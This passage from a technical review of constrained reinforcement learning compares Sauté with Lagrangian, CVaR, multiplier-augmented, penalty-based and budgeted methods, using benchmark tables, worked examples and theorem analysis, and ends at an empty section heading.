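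Five seeds are also few for comparing returns. In *CRAX*, a benchmark of eight robot tasks, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how the uncertainty of a final score shrinks as seeds are added. With five seeds, the 95% confidence interval was about ±22% of the mean. On some tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 because the first runs happened to agree. The tasks differ from those in the Sauté paper, but the 6% gap in return between Sauté and Lagrangian TRPO on Point Goal is small compared with that uncertainty.

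### OmniSafe's results on Safety-Gymnasium

Independent tests are less favorable to Sauté. *On-Policy Algorithms*, the benchmark page of the OmniSafe library, covers 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25 and 10 million training steps. In the six velocity tasks, a simulated animal or robot runs forward and incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed limit. In the eight navigation tasks, a robot drives to goals or presses buttons among hazards. The table lists the mean return, then the mean cost, for eight of the 14 tasks.

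| Task | Sauté PPO | Lagrangian PPO | Sauté TRPO | Lagrangian TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant velocity | 2,979; 16.8 | 3,262; 12.1 | 2,508; 8.0 | 3,042; 19.5 |
| Hopper velocity | 1,651; 17.9 | 962; 14.0 | 1,368; 10.4 | 1,392; 11.2 |
| Humanoid velocity | 6,401; 17.1 | 6,624; 5.9 | 5,759; 15.8 | 6,551; 59.6 |
| Car Goal, level 1 | 7.1; 21.7 | 13.3; 21.7 | 16.7; 23.6 | 27.0; 26.8 |
| Point Goal, level 1 | 7.1; 20.0 | 13.0; 25.8 | 16.2; 29.9 | 18.5; 23.0 |
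| Point Goal, level 2 | 0.8; 14.1 | 2.0; 41.2 | 1.6; 19.0 | 4.6; 26.0 |
| Point Button, level 1 | −1.5; 22.6 | 4.6; 20.8 | −3.1; 9.0 | 6.9; 31.2 |
| Car Button, level 1 | −1.7; 51.9 | 0.3; 55.5 | −2.0; 6.2 | −0.4; 37.5 |

Sauté's mean cost is within the limit on 12 of the 14 tasks with PPO and 11 with TRPO, compared with 8 and 7 for the Lagrangian versions. PID-Lagrangian is within the limit on 8 tasks with PPO and 10 with TRPO. But Sauté has a lower return than the Lagrangian version in 27 of the 28 comparisons. The exception is PPO on Hopper velocity, where the Lagrangian version's return varied widely.

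A stricter limit should lower the return, as long as the agent meets the limit. Sauté may well meet it on the velocity tasks. On Ant velocity with PPO, its cost is 16.8 with a standard deviation of 0.9, compared with 12.1 and a standard deviation of 6.6 for Lagrangian PPO. A method that limits cost in each episode should have a small spread like this.

On the navigation tasks, Sauté does not keep every episode's cost within the budget of 25. For Car Goal at level 1, the mean cost with PPO is 21.7 and the standard deviation is 29.1. If every cost lay between 0 and 25, a mean of 21.7 would allow a standard deviation of at most √(21.7 × 3.3), or about 8.5, so some episodes must have cost far more than 25. The same calculation, or a mean that is itself above 25, shows that Sauté PPO exceeded the budget in some episodes on at least six of the eight navigation tasks. The lack of a safe policy can't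 explain the violations on the Goal tasks, because the hazards there don't move and a robot that starts outside them can stay safe by standing still.

The results are worst on the Button tasks, where both Sauté versions have negative returns on all four. The reward is for getting closer to a target and pressing the right button, so a negative return is worse than an agent would get by not moving. OmniSafe's Simmer variants follow a similar pattern on the navigation tasks.

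The same page has results for a simpler method that ends each episode as soon as its cost reaches the limit. With PPO, this method earned more reward than Sauté on all eight navigation tasks, for example 17.9 against 7.1 on Car Goal at level 1, and less on all six velocity tasks. Its costs on the harder navigation tasks are exactly 25.00 with no spread, so every evaluation reached the limit. Early termination only makes sense as a safety measure if someone can stop the robot at that moment. Still, the comparison shows that an agent can learn to navigate much better under a per-episode limit than Sauté did in these runs.

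### Larger benchmarks

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) trains agents on six tasks based on the video game Doom. The agents see only the game's images, and episodes last up to 2,100 steps. In Armament Burden, the agent carries weapons to a delivery zone and incurs a cost for overloading itself. In Remedy Rush, it collects health items among poisonous ones, and in Collateral Damage, it fires rockets at hostile targets near neutral bystanders. The table gives mean return and mean cost at the easiest level, over five seeds of 500 million steps each. The budgets are approximate because they are inferred from the costs at which PID-Lagrangian settles.

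| Task | Budget | Sauté PPO | Lagrangian PPO | PID-Lagrangian PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | about 50 | 2.3; 32.9 | 7.5; 52.4 | 9.0; 49.8 |
| Remedy Rush | about 5 | 20.5; 9.2 | 36.4; 5.3 | 38.2; 4.9 |
| Collateral Damage | about 5 | 26.1; 7.1 | 29.1; 5.6 | 43.3; 5.0 |

On Remedy Rush and Collateral Damage, Sauté has the lowest return and the highest cost of the three methods. On Armament Burden, it leaves a third of the budget unused, and its return is about a quarter of PID-Lagrangian's. At the hardest level of Collateral Damage, it does stay below the budget, with a cost of 2.8, but its return is 2.7, compared with 14.5 for PID-Lagrangian.

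CRAX has a cost limit of 25 and three levels of difficulty. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method with ten seeds for 500 million steps and counted the tasks on which the method's average cost over 128 test episodes stayed below the limit.

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained PPO | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Sauté PPO | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| PID-Lagrangian PPO | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
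| Lagrangian PPO | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

At every level, Sauté kept the cost within the limit on only one more task than unconstrained PPO, which ignores cost. Sauté met the limit on a task with a reaching robot arm and on one where a walking robot has to step around hazards, but otherwise behaved much like unconstrained PPO. The walking task is weak evidence for Sauté at level 1, because unconstrained PPO met the limit there too. Lagrangian PPO limited cost most reliably but tended to earn low returns. Among the methods within the limit, it had the best return in only 2 of the 24 combinations of task and level, and Sauté had the best return in 1.

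The difference in targets can't explain these results. A policy that keeps the cost of every episode at or below 25 also has an average cost of at most 25, so the limit on the average is easier to meet. A method that aims for the stricter limit may reasonably earn less reward, but its mean cost should not exceed the limit. The Doom results are probably not due to the lack of a safe policy either, because Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy designed those tasks so that agents can always avoid costs.

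The failures must then come from training, or from how the benchmarks implement Sauté. The two benchmarks share a lead author, so they may share implementation choices. Long episodes are one plausible cause, because discounting weakens late penalties. Another is that the Doom agents see only what is in front of them, while the theorems assume that the agent observes the full state.

The flat penalty could explain why some of the costs are so large. On the hardest level of Volcanic Venture, a Doom task in which the agent jumps between platforms above lava, Sauté's mean cost is 247, compared with 49 for PID-Lagrangian and 348 for unconstrained PPO. Once a Sauté agent has used up its budget, it has no incentive to climb out of the lava.

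## Other penalties and other quantities added to the state

Sauté adds the remaining budget z to the state, replaces the reward with −n once z is negative, and aims to keep every episode within budget. Several methods look similar but differ in at least one of these choices, so they offer different guarantees. Chow and colleagues track what is left of a threshold that the algorithm learns. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) adds the Lagrange multiplier to the state. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) tracks accumulated cost and proposes several penalties. *CCPO* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) adapts the size of the penalty during training. For average-reward problems, where tasks never end, Yu and colleagues track how far the agent has fallen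 behind its long-run requirement.

| Method | Added to the state | Penalty | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauté | Remaining budget | −n at every step after overspending | Every episode within budget |
| Chow and colleagues | What is left of a learned threshold | At the end of the episode, in proportion to the excess | CVaR |
| Calvo-Fullana and colleagues | Multiplier | Multiplier times the shortfall, at every step | Long-run averages |
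| Jiang and colleagues | Accumulated cost | Total cost, a constant or the excess, if the episode overspends | Expected cost, chance constraint or expected excess |
| Wang and colleagues | Safety state | Penalty with an adaptive factor | Every episode within budget |
| Yu and colleagues | Accumulated violation | Change in a potential function | Long-run average |

### A learned threshold for the worst episodes

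For a fixed threshold ν, a CVaR limit of d on the total cost C becomes

ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)] / (1 − α) ≤ d.

The added state starts at ν and follows the same update as z. If it is negative when the episode ends, the agent receives a penalty of λ / (1 − α) times the shortfall. Over the episode, the updates divide the state by a power of γ, and discounting multiplies the final penalty by the same power, so the two cancel. The penalty therefore lowers the episode's discounted reward by λ · (C − ν) / (1 − α).

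With α = 0.9, d = 25 and ν = 20, an episode with a cost of 22 gets a penalty of 20λ, although it is within the limit of 25, and an episode with a cost of 70 gets a penalty of 500λ. If one episode in 100 has a cost of 70 and the rest have a cost of 20, the mean excess over ν is 0.5 and the left side of the constraint is exactly 25. The CVaR limit therefore allows a rare episode to have a cost of almost three times d.

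The algorithm has to learn ν and λ as well as the policy. It raises ν when more than a fraction 1 − α of episodes cost at least ν, and lowers it when fewer do. Because the value function takes the added state as an input, one version of the algorithm can estimate the effect of a slightly higher or lower ν without running separate episodes for each. The algorithm updates ν fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest. Chow and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to a locally optimal policy, which may not be the best overall.

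Sauté doesn't need a learned threshold or a multiplier, because its limit applies to each episode separately. Sootla and colleagues add that Chow's extra state suits only the CVaR constraint. They also say it is a less intuitive sign of danger during an episode, because it measures the distance to the learned threshold ν rather than to the budget.

### The multiplier as part of the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues start from a problem that no fixed weights can solve. An agent moves between three regions, R0, R1 and R2. From R0 it must go to R1 or R2, and from either it can stay or return to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of R1 and R2, and otherwise as much time as possible in R0. The agent can solve the problem by choosing between its two available actions with equal probability, since it then spends a third of its time in each region.

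A Lagrangian method would give the agent a reward of 1 for each step in R0, λ₁ for each step in R1 and λ₂ for each step in R2, apart from constants that don't affect its choices. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time in R0, which leaves too little for the other two regions. If the larger weight is above 1, the agent stays forever in the region with that weight. If both weights equal 1, every policy earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't help the agent find the right policy.

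The same difficulty arises whenever the best policy has to randomise, as policy B does in the first section, because for any fixed weights some deterministic policy does at least as well.

The proposed solution is to switch between policies while the agent is running. In training, the agent learns a single policy that takes both the ordinary state and the multipliers as inputs. The algorithm samples many values of the multipliers and holds each one fixed while the policy learns to maximise the corresponding weighted reward. In use, the multipliers start at zero and change after every T₀ steps:

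λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ − η · (share of the last T₀ steps spent in Rᵢ − required share)).

With η = 0.5 and T₀ = 10, ten steps outside R1 raise λ₁ by 0.5 × 1/3, or about 0.17, and ten steps in R1 lower it by about 0.33. After 60 steps outside, λ₁ reaches 1 and the agent is about to switch to staying in R1, if λ₂ is lower. In the simulation by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, the agent alternated between never staying in R1 and always staying there. On average it spent one third of the time in R1, although neither behavior meets the requirements by itself.

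Unless the multiplier hits its floor at zero, it equals η / T₀ times the number of steps by which the agent has fallen short so far. Sootla and colleagues object that an agent can track accumulated cost directly, so it doesn't need the multiplier. They are right for a budget that applies to one episode. For a long-run average, the two designs are more similar than they look, because the multiplier is itself a rescaled running total. The main difference is that the multiplier can't fall below zero, so an agent that has spent far more time in R1 than required can't use the surplus to offset a later shortfall.

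An ordinary Lagrangian method also switches between policies, but it has to relearn the policy each time. In one of the paper's runs, λ₁ passed 1 after about 382,000 rollouts of ten steps each, but the policy didn't change until after about 390,000. The multiplier and the shortfall both kept rising in the meantime. A policy that takes the multiplier as an input can respond at the next update.

The main theorem assumes that some policy exceeds every requirement by a fixed margin, that rewards are bounded, and that the average reward over T₀ steps is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average. It has two conclusions:

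- With probability one, the long-run averages along the agent's actual path meet the requirements.
- The expected long-run reward is within ηB² / 2 of the best possible, where B bounds the difference between any step's reward and its requirement.

A smaller η therefore brings the reward closer to the optimum, but it also makes λ₁ respond more slowly to a shortfall. Starting from zero, λ₁ reaches 1 when the shortfall reaches T₀ / η steps, which is 20 steps at η = 0.5 and 1,000 at η = 0.01.

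"With probability one" means something different here than in the almost-sure constraint, because it refers to an average over an infinite run. No finite stretch affects that average, so an agent could ignore R1 for its first million steps and still satisfy the theorem. The theorem also doesn't identify a single good policy, so the multipliers must keep changing for as long as the agent runs.

In a larger test, an agent moved around a square and had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, respectively. After a million training iterations, it met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. A journal version of the paper appeared in 2024.

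### Penalties that depend on the total cost

Jiang and colleagues return to episodes with a fixed budget. Their added state is the accumulated cost u, which starts at 0 and grows by c at each step. Without discounting of costs, u = d − z, so for a given budget it contains the same information as Sauté's z. The difference lies in the reward:

- r, if u + c ≤ d;
- r − λ · (u + c) / γᵗ, if this step takes the total above d;
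- r − λ · c / γᵗ, if the total was already above d.

The penalty at the step where the total cost first exceeds the budget covers all the cost so far, and the penalty at each later step covers only that step's cost. Discounting multiplies each penalty by γᵗ, which cancels the division by γᵗ, so the penalties reduce an episode's return by λC if it exceeds the budget and by nothing otherwise.

This corrects two weaknesses of the Sauté penalty. Further damage now lowers the reward even after the budget is gone, and a late violation is penalized as much as an early one. However, the factor 1 / γᵗ that corrects for time grows quickly. At γ = 0.99, it is 7.5 at step 200 and about 23,000 at step 1,000, which could cause numerical trouble in long episodes. The reward also depends on the step number t, which is not part of the paper's augmented state.

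The new penalty can also make policies optimal that no fixed penalty per unit of cost can, such as the medium route in the earlier example with three routes. Under Jiang's reward, the medium route keeps its full reward of 8 and the fast route is worth 25 − 50λ, so the agent takes the medium route for every λ above 0.34.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that their penalty tends to give lower costs than a Lagrangian penalty with the same λ. They prove only that within-budget episodes contribute at least as much to the mean cost under their penalty as under the Lagrangian one, and lower costs don't follow from this in general. Suppose the agent can either do nothing or accept a gamble that earns 20 and costs 20 or 30 with equal probability, again with a budget of 25. At λ = 1, the Lagrangian penalty subtracts the cost of both outcomes, so the gamble is worth 20 − 25 = −5 and the agent declines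 it. Jiang's reward subtracts the cost only when it is 30, so the gamble is worth 20 − 15 = 5, and the agent accepts it and exceeds the budget half the time.

### How large the penalty has to be

Let G be the difference between the best reward with no limit and the best reward among policies that never overspend. A policy that never overspends pays no penalty, so the optimal policy for the reshaped reward must do at least as well as the best of these. Its ordinary reward can be at most G higher, so its expected penalty is at most G:

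λ · E[C, counting only episodes with C > d] ≤ G.

C exceeds d in each episode counted here, so λ · d · P(C > d) ≤ G. Choosing λ ≥ G / (δ · d) therefore keeps the probability of exceeding the budget at or below δ. This result appears in the earlier version of the paper, *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023).

To limit the mean cost, let φ be d minus the most that within-budget episodes can add to the mean under any policy. If λ ≥ G / φ, overspent episodes add at most φ, so the mean cost is at most d.

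In the first section's example, the risky route earns 10 at a cost of 50, the free route earns 4 at no cost, and d = 25. Here G = 6 and φ = 25, so λ ≥ 0.24 guarantees that the mean cost stays within the budget, and λ ≥ 4.8 guarantees that the probability of overspending is at most 5%. Both conditions are stricter than necessary, because the agent stops taking the risky route once λ exceeds 0.12.

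The condition on the mean also fails if some policy uses exactly 25 in every episode, because φ is then zero and no finite λ satisfies the condition. A better proof would not fix this. When all other episodes use exactly 25, even one episode in a million that goes over raises the mean above the limit.

Both conditions guarantee that the policy meets the constraint, but not that it is the best policy that does. In the same example, policy B is the best under the average limit, but the reshaped reward makes the agent always take the risky route if λ is below 0.12 and always take the free route if λ is above 0.12. At exactly 0.12, all mixtures tie, as in the three-region problem.

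### Other versions of the penalty

Two variants come closer to being equivalent to a constrained problem. All three penalties appear below, for episodes with steps numbered 0 to T.

| Total penalty if C > d | Guarantee for the optimal policy |
|---|---|
| λC | Meets the expected-cost or chance constraint if λ is large enough |
| λ · (T + 1) | Best policy for a chance constraint at some risk level of at most G / (λT) |
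| λ · (C − d) | Best policy for a limit on E[max(C − d, 0)] at some level of at most G / λ |

The second variant, from the 2023 version, applies a penalty of λ · (t + 1) at the step t where the agent exceeds the budget and λ at each later step, all divided by γᵗ. If the agent exceeds the budget later, fewer steps remain to penalize, but the first penalty is larger, so the total stays the same. The total is also the same however far the agent exceeds the budget, as a chance constraint requires.

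Under these equivalences, every λ corresponds to some risk level, but a designer usually starts from a risk level, and there may be no λ that produces the best policy for it. With a constant penalty K for overspending, the agent in the example always takes the risky route if K is below 6 and never does if K is above 6. The best policy for a 5% risk takes that route in one episode out of 20 and earns 4.3, but no K makes it the only optimal policy. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, writing that the theorems show only that equivalence holds at some confidence levels.

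They describe the third variant as a CVaR constraint, but it limits the expected excess of C over a fixed d instead of minimizing over ν. This still limits CVaR, because setting ν = d in the definition gives CVaR_α(C) ≤ d + E[max(C − d, 0)] / (1 − α). With d = 25, α = 0.9 and an expected excess of 0.5, the CVaR is at most 30.

### A toy comparison and the reported results

Jiang and colleagues compare their penalty with Sauté's on a six-state problem with a cost limit of 4. Two paths each have a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, and a third has a reward of 3 and a cost of 3. With Sauté's infinite penalty, the policy always takes the third path. For the other methods, they require each path to have a probability of at least 0.1, and the penalised policies take the three paths with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The average reward is then 4, and the average cost is 3.4, although the paper gives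 3.8. They conclude that the infinite penalty is too conservative.

But the extra reward comes entirely from the minimum probabilities, which force the agent to exceed the limit in a fifth of episodes. If the limit applied only to the average cost, the agent could take the high-cost paths half the time, for an average reward of 5.5 at an average cost of exactly 4, so the penalised policies are far from the best under an average limit. Jiang's penalty needs a λ of only 1.1 here, compared with 2.6 for the Lagrangian penalty, but the smaller value is not an advantage in itself because the two penalties penalise different quantities.

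For larger problems, they built the penalty into two standard algorithms, DQN and SAC. Training starts with a high λ. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm lowers λ by 5% if every episode stayed below the limit, until λ reaches a fixed minimum. It never raises λ. This rule is stricter than the limit on the average used in most of the tests. According to the 2023 version, the starting value and the minimum may need tuning for each environment.

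On a grid with pits and a limit of 2, both algorithms met the average limit after about 1,000 episodes, while the two constrained methods they were compared with exceeded it. On Point Goal and Car Goal from Safety-Gymnasium, with a limit of 15, the SAC version had the highest return of the methods within the limit; CPO had about the same return but exceeded the limit. On a driving task with a CVaR limit, the SAC version did slightly better than WCSAC, a method designed for that constraint. Each result is an average over five runs.

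These results are weak evidence about the penalty alone, because the SAC version also allows only actions for which the cost so far plus the estimated future cost is within the limit. The paper nevertheless presents not needing cost estimates as an advantage of the approach. Jiang and colleagues also did not train Sauté on the same tasks. They left out chance constraints because they knew of no existing method to compare with, although Chow and colleagues had published one.

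Wang and colleagues' *CCPO* method keeps Sauté's almost-sure target and combines a safety state with penalty factors that adapt during training. It also adds a "safety promotion function", which makes the objective more conservative so that the agent learns to respect the limit sooner. Wang and colleagues prove that the method converges. In tests with one and several constraints, they report faster convergence, nearly the same reward as other methods, and almost-sure safety, though tests alone can't establish the last of these. Because the penalty factors adapt, the reward changes while the agent is learning, as in a Lagrangian method.

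### A running total for tasks that never end

Yu and colleagues wanted a reward that stays fixed. An episode budget makes no sense in their setting, because the agent runs without resets and its constraint applies to a long-run average. One of their examples is a wireless transmitter that should minimize power use while keeping the average delay below a limit.

Suppose a robot may incur an average cost of 0.2 per step. The added state x, the accumulated violation, starts at 0 and changes by c − 0.2 at each step, where c is that step's cost. A step with a cost of 1 raises x by 0.8, and a step with no cost lowers it by 0.2. A positive x means the robot's average cost so far is above 0.2, so the sign is the opposite of z's.

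The reshaped reward is

r̃ = r + Φ(x) − Φ(x′),

where x′ is the accumulated violation after the step. Φ is a Huber potential, a function that is flat at first, then curved, then straight:

- Φ(x) = 0 for x ≤ 0;
- Φ(x) = Λx² / (2W) for 0 < x ≤ W;
- Φ(x) = Λ · (x − W/2) for x > W.

The constant Λ is the steepest slope, and W is the point where the curve becomes a straight line. With Λ = 2 and W = 10, the curved part is x² / 10 and the straight part is 2x − 10.

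| Change in x | Φ before | Φ after | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 5 to 6 | 2.5 | 3.6 | −1.1 |
| 6 to 5 | 3.6 | 2.5 | +1.1 |
| 20 to 21 | 30 | 32 | −2 |

The penalty for one more unit of violation rises with the amount already accumulated, much as a Lagrange multiplier does, but it never exceeds Λ. In Calvo-Fullana's method, the policy for each multiplier is optimized as if that multiplier were permanent, whereas here the agent plans for the fact that a violation now will raise the penalty for later ones.

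### Why the payments reduce to one final term

When x goes from 0 to 1 to 2 and back to 1, the payments are −0.1, −0.3 and +0.3. They add up to −0.1, which is −Φ(1). In general, each step's Φ(x′) is the next step's Φ(x), with the opposite sign, so everything cancels except the first and last terms. Since Φ(0) = 0, the total over T steps is

Σ r̃ = Σ r − Φ(x at the end).

An agent that maximises the reshaped total therefore maximises ordinary reward minus a penalty for the violation remaining at the end. The reward function never changes. By contrast, in the analysis by Yu and colleagues, a Lagrangian method that updates its multiplier once per planning block of H steps has an extra error of order √(HT), which grows faster than √T because H has to grow with T.

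The bounded slope keeps the reward adjustment at each step small. If Φ continued as x² / 10, a step from 1,000 to 1,001 would lower the reward by about 200, while ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1. Such large adjustments would enter the error bounds and worsen their dependence on T. With the Huber potential, no adjustment exceeds Λ, because x changes by at most 1 per step.

The curved part of the penalty handles random fluctuations. At x = 5, moving up by 1 raises the penalty by 1.1 and moving down by 1 lowers it by 0.9, so a fair coin toss between the two raises it by 0.1 on average. This average increase shrinks as W grows, and the algorithm sets W = √T.

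The slope must also be steep enough to deter permanent overspending. Up to smaller terms, the most reward that a unit of violation can bring over a long run is λ*, the best fixed multiplier. Suppose some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin of κ per step. Its ordinary reward is at least 0, so its weighted reward with multiplier λ* is at least λ*κ. The highest possible weighted reward with that multiplier equals the best permitted average reward, which is at most 1. Therefore λ* is at most 1 / κ, and the algorithm sets Λ = 2 / κ, which is at least twice λ*.

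### Regret and violation of order √T

The proof first shows that planning with the fixed reward keeps the sum of regret and final potential small:

regret + Φ(x) ≤ a term of order √T.

Since Φ is never negative, the regret is at most of order √T. The bound on the violation takes another step, because regret can be negative when the agent earns extra reward by overspending. That extra reward is at most about λ*x, so Φ(x) − λ*x is also at most of order √T. Beyond W, the potential is Λx − ΛW / 2, which gives

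(Λ − λ*) · x ≤ ΛW / 2 + a term of order √T.

If W = √T and Λ is at least twice λ*, x is also at most of order √T. Both bounds hold with high probability, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average violation per step therefore shrinks like 1 / √T.

Yu and colleagues describe the method as the first computationally efficient one to achieve this rate when the agent can travel between all the states that matter in the long run, though some policies may get stuck in one part of them. The best previous guarantee for an efficient method was of order T^{2/3}. For a million steps, the two rates are 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants.

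However, the bounds have large constants. They contain the factor S²A, for S states and A actions, which is 100,000 for 100 states and 10 actions. Regret can't exceed T when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so in this example the bound is uninformative until T exceeds about 10 billion. The algorithm also requires κ, the reward and constraint functions, and the amount by which two long-run value functions vary between states.

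In a test of 32,000 steps on a small chain of states, averaged over ten trials, the new method's regret and violation both grew more slowly than T. Two of the earlier methods accumulated violation in proportion to T, and one of them earned more reward than the best permitted policy by doing so. A third, which uses a changing multiplier, had higher regret and violation than the new method.

None of this makes individual episodes safe. A total violation of 1,000 in a million steps is consistent with a bound of order √T, and it could come from 1,250 consecutive steps at a cost of 1 when the allowance is 0.2. The agent may also build up a much larger violation and make up for it later, since the penalties cancel out when x returns to zero. Unused allowance also accumulates without limit. After 10,000 steps at zero cost, x is −2,000, and the agent could then incur a cost of 1 at each of the next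 2,500 steps without any penalty. This may be acceptable for a transmitter's average delay, but a robot arm that breaks after 25 units of damage would break within the first 25 of those steps.

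## One policy for many budgets, and budgets that change during training

An operator may want to allow a robot 40 units of damage on one job and 80 on the next. A Lagrangian method trained for one limit has to train again for the other, but an agent that observes its remaining budget z may not need to. A new episode with a budget of 40 looks the same to this agent as one that began with 80, has used half of it and is back in its starting state. In theory, the Bellman equation on the augmented state gives the best value V(s, z) for every z, so an optimal Sauté policy is optimal for every starting budget.

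### Changing the budget after training

In the Sauté paper, Sootla and colleagues tested how far this holds for trained networks, apparently on the double pendulum. They trained separate policies for budgets of 40, 60 and 80, with five seeds each, then ran the policies trained for 60 with starting budgets of 40 and 80. These did about as well as the policies trained for those budgets, except that a few episodes went over the limit. Another set of policies, trained with starting budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100, stayed within the limits more reliably.

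With undiscounted costs, an agent trained only with a budget of 60 never encounters a remaining budget z above 60, so it has to extrapolate when given a budget of 80. It reaches z = 40 only partway through an episode. Randomizing the starting budget during training lets the agent also start episodes at budgets like 40 and 80.

The wrapper shown earlier divides z by d, so an input of 0.5 means 20 units left under a budget of 40 but 40 under a budget of 80. A policy for many budgets has to divide z by a fixed number, such as the largest budget in training. If that number is 100, the input starts at 0.4 for a budget of 40.

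### An allowance for the average

z records what is left after costs that the agent has actually incurred. Under an average limit, another quantity can play the part of a budget: the expected future cost that the agent still allows itself. The agent can divide this allowance unequally among possible futures.

Suppose an agent is sent at random down branch A or branch B, with equal probability. Each unit of cost yields 1 unit of reward on A and 3 on B. The agent can incur up to 20 units of cost on either branch, and its budget at the start is 10.

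| Plan | Cost on A | Cost on B | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same allowance on both branches | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| All of it on B | 0 | 20 | 10 | 30 |

The second plan meets an average limit of 10 and earns 50% more. It breaks a per-episode limit of 10, because half of the episodes cost 20. The remaining budget z is 10 on both branches because the agent has spent nothing yet, but the allowance b is 0 on A and 20 on B.

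Boutilier and Lu (2016), in *Budget Allocation Using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, introduced the budgeted Markov decision process, in which policies and values depend on the available budget. They wanted to share one pool of money among many separate processes, and they tested the method on online advertising. They show that the optimal value never falls as the budget grows and that the curve is concave, so each further unit of budget adds no more than the one before. When the limit applies to average spending, the curve is concave because an agent with a budget of 10 can toss a coin between its best plan for 0 and its best plan for 20, so the value at 10 is at least the average of the values at 0 and 20.

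When the value curves are concave, a greedy algorithm shares the pool optimally by giving each unit of budget to the process whose curve is steepest at that point. The knapsack problems in the section on hardness were difficult because the agent had to take or leave each item whole, but under an average limit it can take an item with some probability.

A limit on average cost also suits a large pool. If each of 10,000 independent customers costs 0 or 20 with equal probability, the total cost has a mean of 100,000 and a standard deviation of only 1,000. This averaging doesn't help a single robot that breaks after 10 units of damage.

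### Choosing the next allowance together with the action

The algorithm of Boutilier and Lu needs a known model and finitely many states. *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) extends the idea to continuous states and to learning from samples. The budget is part of both the state and the action. An agent in state s with budget b picks an action a and a next budget b′, then moves to the state (s′, b′).

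Every choice has two values, the expected future reward Q_r and the expected future cost Q_c, both with discount factor γ. The agent picks probabilities over its choices (a, b′) so as to

maximise E[Q_r] subject to E[Q_c] ≤ b,

and it breaks ties in favor of lower cost. The budgeted Bellman equation is then

Q(s, b, a, b′) = (r(s, a), c(s, a)) + γ · E[Q at (s′, b′), under the choice that solves this small problem there].

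Where an ordinary Bellman equation has a simple maximum, the algorithm here has to solve a constrained problem at every state and allowance. We can solve it quickly by plotting each choice as a point, with cost on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical one, and stretching a string over the top of the points. The solution lies on the string directly above the allowance b, so the agent mixes at most two choices. In the first section's example, the free route is the point (0, 4) and the risky route is (50, 10). With b = 25, the agent takes the risky route with probability 25 / 50, which is policy B. With b = 10, the probability is 0.2 and the average reward is 5.2.

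The formulation has a weakness that Carrara and colleagues don't discuss. The agent fixes b′ before it knows the next state, so it carries the same b′ into branches A and B. It earns 20 with b′ = 10, but with b′ = 20 it would spend 20 on both branches and exceed its allowance. By contrast, Carrara and colleagues report that Boutilier and Lu's algorithm sorts the possible next states by the value they offer per unit of cost. A step like this could give 0 to A and 20 to B.

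The two branches appear to be a counterexample to the paper's claim that the policy that solves the small problem everywhere is optimal from every state and allowance. The paper defines the best value at the start over all policies with an expected cost of at most 10 from there, including the one that spends nothing on A and 20 on B and earns 30. But a policy that is also optimal when it starts on A with an allowance of 20 has to spend 20 there. The proof assumes that the continuation respects b′ in each next state separately, which the overall limit doesn't require. The resulting policy still meets the average limit, but it can earn less than the limit allows when the next state is random.

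### Why the updates may not converge

Repeated updates with the ordinary Bellman equation shrink the difference between any two guesses at the value function. Carrara and colleagues prove that this fails for the budgeted equation whenever there are at least two actions.

Their counterexample uses two guesses that agree about reward and differ slightly about cost. For example, the allowance could be 0.01, with one action earning a reward of 0 and the other 1 / γ. Under the first guess, the actions' costs are 0 and 0.01, so the agent can take the better one. Under the second, they are 0.01 and 0.02, so it can't. One update turns a difference of 0.01 in cost into a difference of γ · (1 / γ) = 1 in reward. Scaling down the allowance and costs together makes the reward difference larger relative to the cost difference, without limit.

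So the updates aren't guaranteed to converge, and the equation may have more than one solution. Carrara and colleagues conjecture that the difference does shrink if an extra unit of expected cost never changes the expected reward by more than some L < 1 / γ − 1. At γ = 0.99, that limit is about 0.01 units of reward. This is a strong condition, and their proof sketch doesn't show that the updates preserve it. The updates did converge in their experiments.

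### One network instead of ten

The learning algorithm, Budgeted Fitted-Q, works on a batch of recorded steps. It uses the current network to compute the right-hand side of the budgeted equation for each step, fits the network to the results, and repeats. To collect the steps, the agent starts each episode with a budget drawn at random from the whole range. In a maze with a risky, rewarding corridor and a safe, less rewarding one, agents that explored for reward alone explored the risky corridor almost exclusively, and policies trained on their data did badly at low budgets. Agents that started with random budgets collected data from both corridors, and policies trained on that data did well across the range.

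Carrara and colleagues then compared the method with a Lagrangian baseline that trains ten policies with different fixed multipliers. In one test, a telephone booking system could ask callers to speak, which risked recognition errors, or to use the keypad, which risked a hang-up. Hang-ups counted as the cost. In the other test, a car on a two-lane road could overtake slow traffic in the oncoming lane, and the budget was the share of time it could spend there.

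A single budgeted network earned almost as much as the ten Lagrangian policies and varied less between seeds. It respected every budget in the booking task. In the driving task, a car with a budget of zero still spent about 10% of its time in the oncoming lane, although a zero limit on average cost allows no time there at all. Carrara and colleagues suggest that errors in the estimated cost may be responsible.

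### Learning from recorded data

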